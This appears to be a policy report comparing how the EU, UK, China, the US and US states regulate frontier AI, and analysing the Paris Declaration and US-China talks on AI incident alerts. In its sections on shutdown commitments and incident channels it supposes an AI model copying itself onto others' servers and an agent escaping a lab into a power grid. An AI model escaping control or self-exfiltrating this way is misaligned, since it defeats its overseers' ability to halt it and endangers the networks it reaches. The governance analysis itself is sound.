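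The table shows what happens to three versions of the hypothetical model that are equally good at hacking but took different amounts of computing power to train.

| Operations used in training | EU | California and New York | US federal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | Not presumed to have systemic risk, but the Commission can designate it | Not covered | Depends on the classified cyber test |
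| 6 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Same |
| 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Same |

Only the federal trigger treats the three alike, which is right if the danger is hacking. But it has two large drawbacks. Somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rules apply, and the result depends on the test, including how much computing power the testers let the model use. A compute threshold can impose duties during training, because a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts. The summer's incidents showed that a model may already be dangerous during training.

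Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had called a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He thought the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. An argument against a company's own interest deserves some extra credit, but Anthropic already has to meet the EU's duties at 10^25, so a similar American rule would cost it fairly little.

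McCandlish also blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In an account of SB 53, Pho instead attributes this to the law's narrow definition of an incident. Both may have contributed, in which case California would have to change the definition as well as the threshold to cover similar incidents.

A lower threshold creates more work for regulators over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. An office of about 40 people cannot examine 300 models closely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, also concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

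Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would catch a steady and manageable 14 to 16 models a year. But companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders might not know where the threshold was. It would also exempt the most efficient developers, the same problem seen in Anthropic's figures.

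OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss as another measure for companies' own limits. It shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that it leaves out the effects of later reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different hacking skills.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an early defence of compute thresholds, recommended that regulators update them and combine them with other measures. Experience in 2026 supports that advice. Training compute works well as a simple first filter for deciding which companies should assess their models and report the results. Tests of what a model can do are a better basis for more burdensome steps, such as limiting early access to trusted users. The EU comes closest to this combination, because it starts with compute,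 requires evaluations and lets the Commission add models that fall below the threshold. Anthropic's proposal to apply the 10^25 threshold only to large developers would also spare small companies and limit the number of models covered.

### The systems compared

The table describes the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| System | Trigger | Duties before release | Incident reporting | Loss of control | Enforcement |
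|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce risks; secure the weights | Serious incidents without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | One of four risks that Code signatories must assess | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; orders to restrict or recall a model |
| UK | None in law; the institute chooses models to test | None; voluntary testing | No duty specific to frontier AI | The institute researches and tests for it | None |
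| China | Offering a service that could influence public opinion | Security assessment, mainly of content; registration | Network operators report significant cyber incidents within 1 to 4 hours | A principle in the non-binding 2025 framework | Fines, inspections and suspension of services |
| US federal | Classified cyber test | None; voluntary review for up to 30 days | No statutory duty; the SI Force has told companies to report | Not part of the review; the accord's signatories promise monitoring | No direct penalty; indirect powers such as export controls |
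| California | More than 10^26 training operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a risk summary | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Framework must cover it; incidents count only in limited cases | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same, plus registration | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | Same as California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

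## Does the United States join international agreements on AI safety?

The Trump administration opposes any international body with authority over AI, and it has signed joint statements on AI safety only when they required very little of it. It declined to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025 and did not join the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which was signed by nine governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and six other companies. In September 2026 it agreed with China to hold talks on AI risk and set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of these documents is legally binding.

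The Biden administration had been more willing to sign international agreements on AI safety. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, it joined China and 26 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control" in frontier AI.

### From Paris to New Delhi

The statement at the Paris summit of February 2025 called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, for wider access in poorer countries, and for less market concentration. It barely covered frontier models and did not call for testing them. The United States did not sign, and its closest thing to an explanation was Vance's speech at the summit, in which he attacked excessive regulation. Britain also refused to sign, but for almost the opposite reason, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

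In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House objected more broadly that international bodies, including the United Nations and the G7, had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of their work on standards.

The United States did sign a declaration at the next summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including China, endorsed the declaration, which supported secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration gave nobody any power over American companies.

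### Evian and the Security Council

In June 2026, Trump attended the G7 summit in Evian, France, which included a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and six smaller developers were due to attend.

Other governments arrived worried that the United States could cut off their access to advanced models. A few days earlier, American export controls had led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", and Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE told Chan that countries cut off from advanced models could be extremely vulnerable. This concern makes a safety agreement led by Washington harder for these allies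 to accept, since Washington could use the same powers to withhold useful models as well as dangerous ones.

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. As a permanent member, the United States can veto any resolution, so the council cannot impose limits on AI that Washington opposes. Kratsios had told the council a year earlier that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

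The Paris Declaration cites both of these meetings and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as groundwork for cooperation. It does not give the call's terms or name its supporters, so the citation is not evidence that the United States supports the call.

### What the Paris Declaration contains

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but drops the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

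The table shows the main provisions and how firmly the signatories committed to them.

| Subject | What the declaration provides | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | A shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | A commitment without a date |
| Publication | Non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and a public repository | Agreed, without a date |
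| Independent assessment | Developers support outside evaluation of their models | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers can restrict, pause or shut down models, including during training and internal use | A commitment, limited to operations within the developer's control |
| Incident reporting | Sharing of information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and about early signs of serious harm | Signatories "recognize the value" of improving it |
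| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels for employees and others | A commitment without a date |
| Liability | Laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments recognise the need |
| Open weights | Action on the removal of safeguards from published models | Developers acknowledge the risk |

The common framework is to cover misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, and also "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The test in Trump's June order on pre-release reviews covers only the first of these.

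The shutdown promise is probably the most useful for AI control. It applies during training and internal use, and none of the four layers in the White House accord includes anything like it. OpenAI may already comply, since it has described a central system for halting jobs. But the words "within their control" exclude the hardest cases, because a developer cannot shut down weights that people have downloaded or a copy that a model has made of itself on somebody else's servers.

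The clause on incidents usefully covers warning signs as well as harm, so it would include a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover. However, it is a weaker commitment because the signatories promised only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. They did not define a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

Another clause commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This commitment has substance in the European Union, where the AI Act applies. But no US federal authority has set a compulsory safety standard for frontier models, so at the federal level an American company can comply without changing anything.

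Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement. Stanciuc also points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Two companies could test their models in the same way, publish comparable results and still disagree about how much hacking ability makes a model too dangerous to release. The declaration does lack enforcement, but comparable results are more valuable than the criticism suggests, because governments could not agree on a limit without them.

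### Why the United States did not sign

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris talks, but the United States did not sign. The administration does not appear to have given a public reason.

The administration's earlier statements suggest some likely reasons the United States did not sign the declaration. The declaration calls for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and for oversight by national authorities throughout a model's life, whereas the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The liability clause could also have been a problem while Congress was still debating whether people should be able to sue developers. Competition with China explains less of the decision, because the declaration does not ask anyone to slow down and would have left the United States free to set its own standards.

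Of the six companies that signed Trump's accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris. Of the nine developers expected at the Evian lunch, only Google was missing from the first list of Paris signatories. Meta signed only the American accord, which Mark Zuckerberg drafted after pitching the idea at a state dinner for Xi, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft attended the White House event without signing, then signed in Paris.

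Macron overstated the result when he wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility, since the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain, which did sign, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so neither could avoid the subject there as easily as in Paris.

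### What the United States still does with others

The main technical forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where CAISI represents the United States. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

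The network has no power over developers. Its members compare testing methods, partly through joint exercises in which several institutes run similar tests and investigate why their results differ. American, British and Singaporean testers led the first exercise in 2024, on a Meta model with published weights. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or could carry out cyberattacks.

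Such exercises matter because small choices in a test can change a score considerably. For instance, a model may refuse a request in English but accept it in another language. If two governments get different results for the same model, they need to know whether the difference is real or comes from their test settings.

The United States also tests models with Britain alone, as it did for the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Joint testing of unreleased American models is less certain, because it is unclear whether the unpublished August framework allows companies to share those models with foreign governments.

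The Paris Declaration names the network as a way to make evaluation methods and results more comparable. If CAISI remains active in the network, the United States could therefore help carry out part of a declaration it did not sign.

The United States is much more willing to sign agreements that protect technology from rivals. In mid-November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), the declaration aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Japan and Britain had signed the Paris Declaration about a week earlier, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two.

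No EU country was among the signatories in San Francisco. A few days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported opposition in Europe to American plans for a closer alliance. An agreement against unauthorised transfer can make safety easier to maintain, because a stolen model reaches people who never agreed to its safeguards. But it doesn't prevent a model from causing damage while its owner is still training it.

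### Talks with China

The United States and China already had one narrow agreement on AI when Trump returned to office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI, money laundering and infectious diseases among the subjects on which the two countries could work together, Fortune (2025) reported. Their talks produced a one-year partial rollback of trade and technology controls. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which Trump did not attend, Xi then proposed a world AI organisation. APEC's members, including the United States and China, approved a joint declaration and a pact on AI there, according to The Express Tribune.

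Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026. In a White House memo shortly before the summit, Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Afterward, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the governments. The Standard reports that this confirmed earlier remarks by Bessent. Soon after the summit, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China had set no date for the dialogue and that the United States had issued no similar statement.

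On September 20, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a "communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) uses the term "AI".

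On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the talks to include best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects, so they were still only an American agenda.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they only discussed or proposed |
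|---|---|---|
| South Korea, October and November 2025 | A partial rollback of trade and technology controls | Cooperation on AI; Xi's proposal for a world AI body |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI between the governments | Cyberattacks, which Trump said he had raised with Xi |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November; a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
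| Before the Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | No new commitment | Testing before release; human judgement over AI |

Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen around the APEC summit of 18 and 19 November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the AI talks, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert (Mercer, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

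### What an incident channel could do

If an AI agent broke out of a test in a Chinese laboratory and entered the network of an American power company, it would look to the United States very much like a Chinese government attack. With a quick message, Beijing could explain what had happened and help the company remove the agent before either military responded.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that Mercer summarises, Christopher LaRoche compares this with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Without them, the American officials who received the message might take it for a cover story.

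A more basic problem is that a government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. American developers have no statutory duty to report such incidents to the federal government, and China's reporting rules may not cover the laboratory that lost control of the agent. Each country would need to close the gap in its own reporting rules before the other could rely on its alerts.

### Does rivalry rule out restraint?

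Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has also argued against giving up any ground to it. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

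Each government might prefer that both slow down, but would be worse off if it slowed down alone. If the United States paused for six months and China did not, the United States could lose most of the lead that CAISI estimates it has. Neither side could easily check whether the other had slowed down. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, each could use satellites to count the other's launch sites. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a frontier model or serving customers.

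Supporters of cooperation between the United States and China point to dangers that neither country can keep out. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory may attack any network it can reach, and criminals can use an American or Chinese model against either country. A contributor to DigiChina's expert forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw the effort to build institutions for such "mutual vulnerabilities" as one of the May summit's most profound achievements. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, a view close to the Chinese government's own. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for joint work on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the mistrust.

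The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of agreement. Rivalry is a strong reason to reject a limit on development that nobody can verify, but a much weaker reason to refuse alerts, which take little effort and which each side can stop sending if the other abuses them. In a rough Cold War parallel, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit strategic missiles, and they remained rivals throughout.

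Joint work on testing and containment is harder to judge. A better method for stopping an agent from escaping would protect both countries, whoever invented it. But it could also make a rival's military AI more dependable, and a detailed test of hacking ability could reveal which attacks American models can already carry out. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details. Methods for logging what an agent does or halting a training run would be sensible candidates because they reveal little about a model's capabilities.
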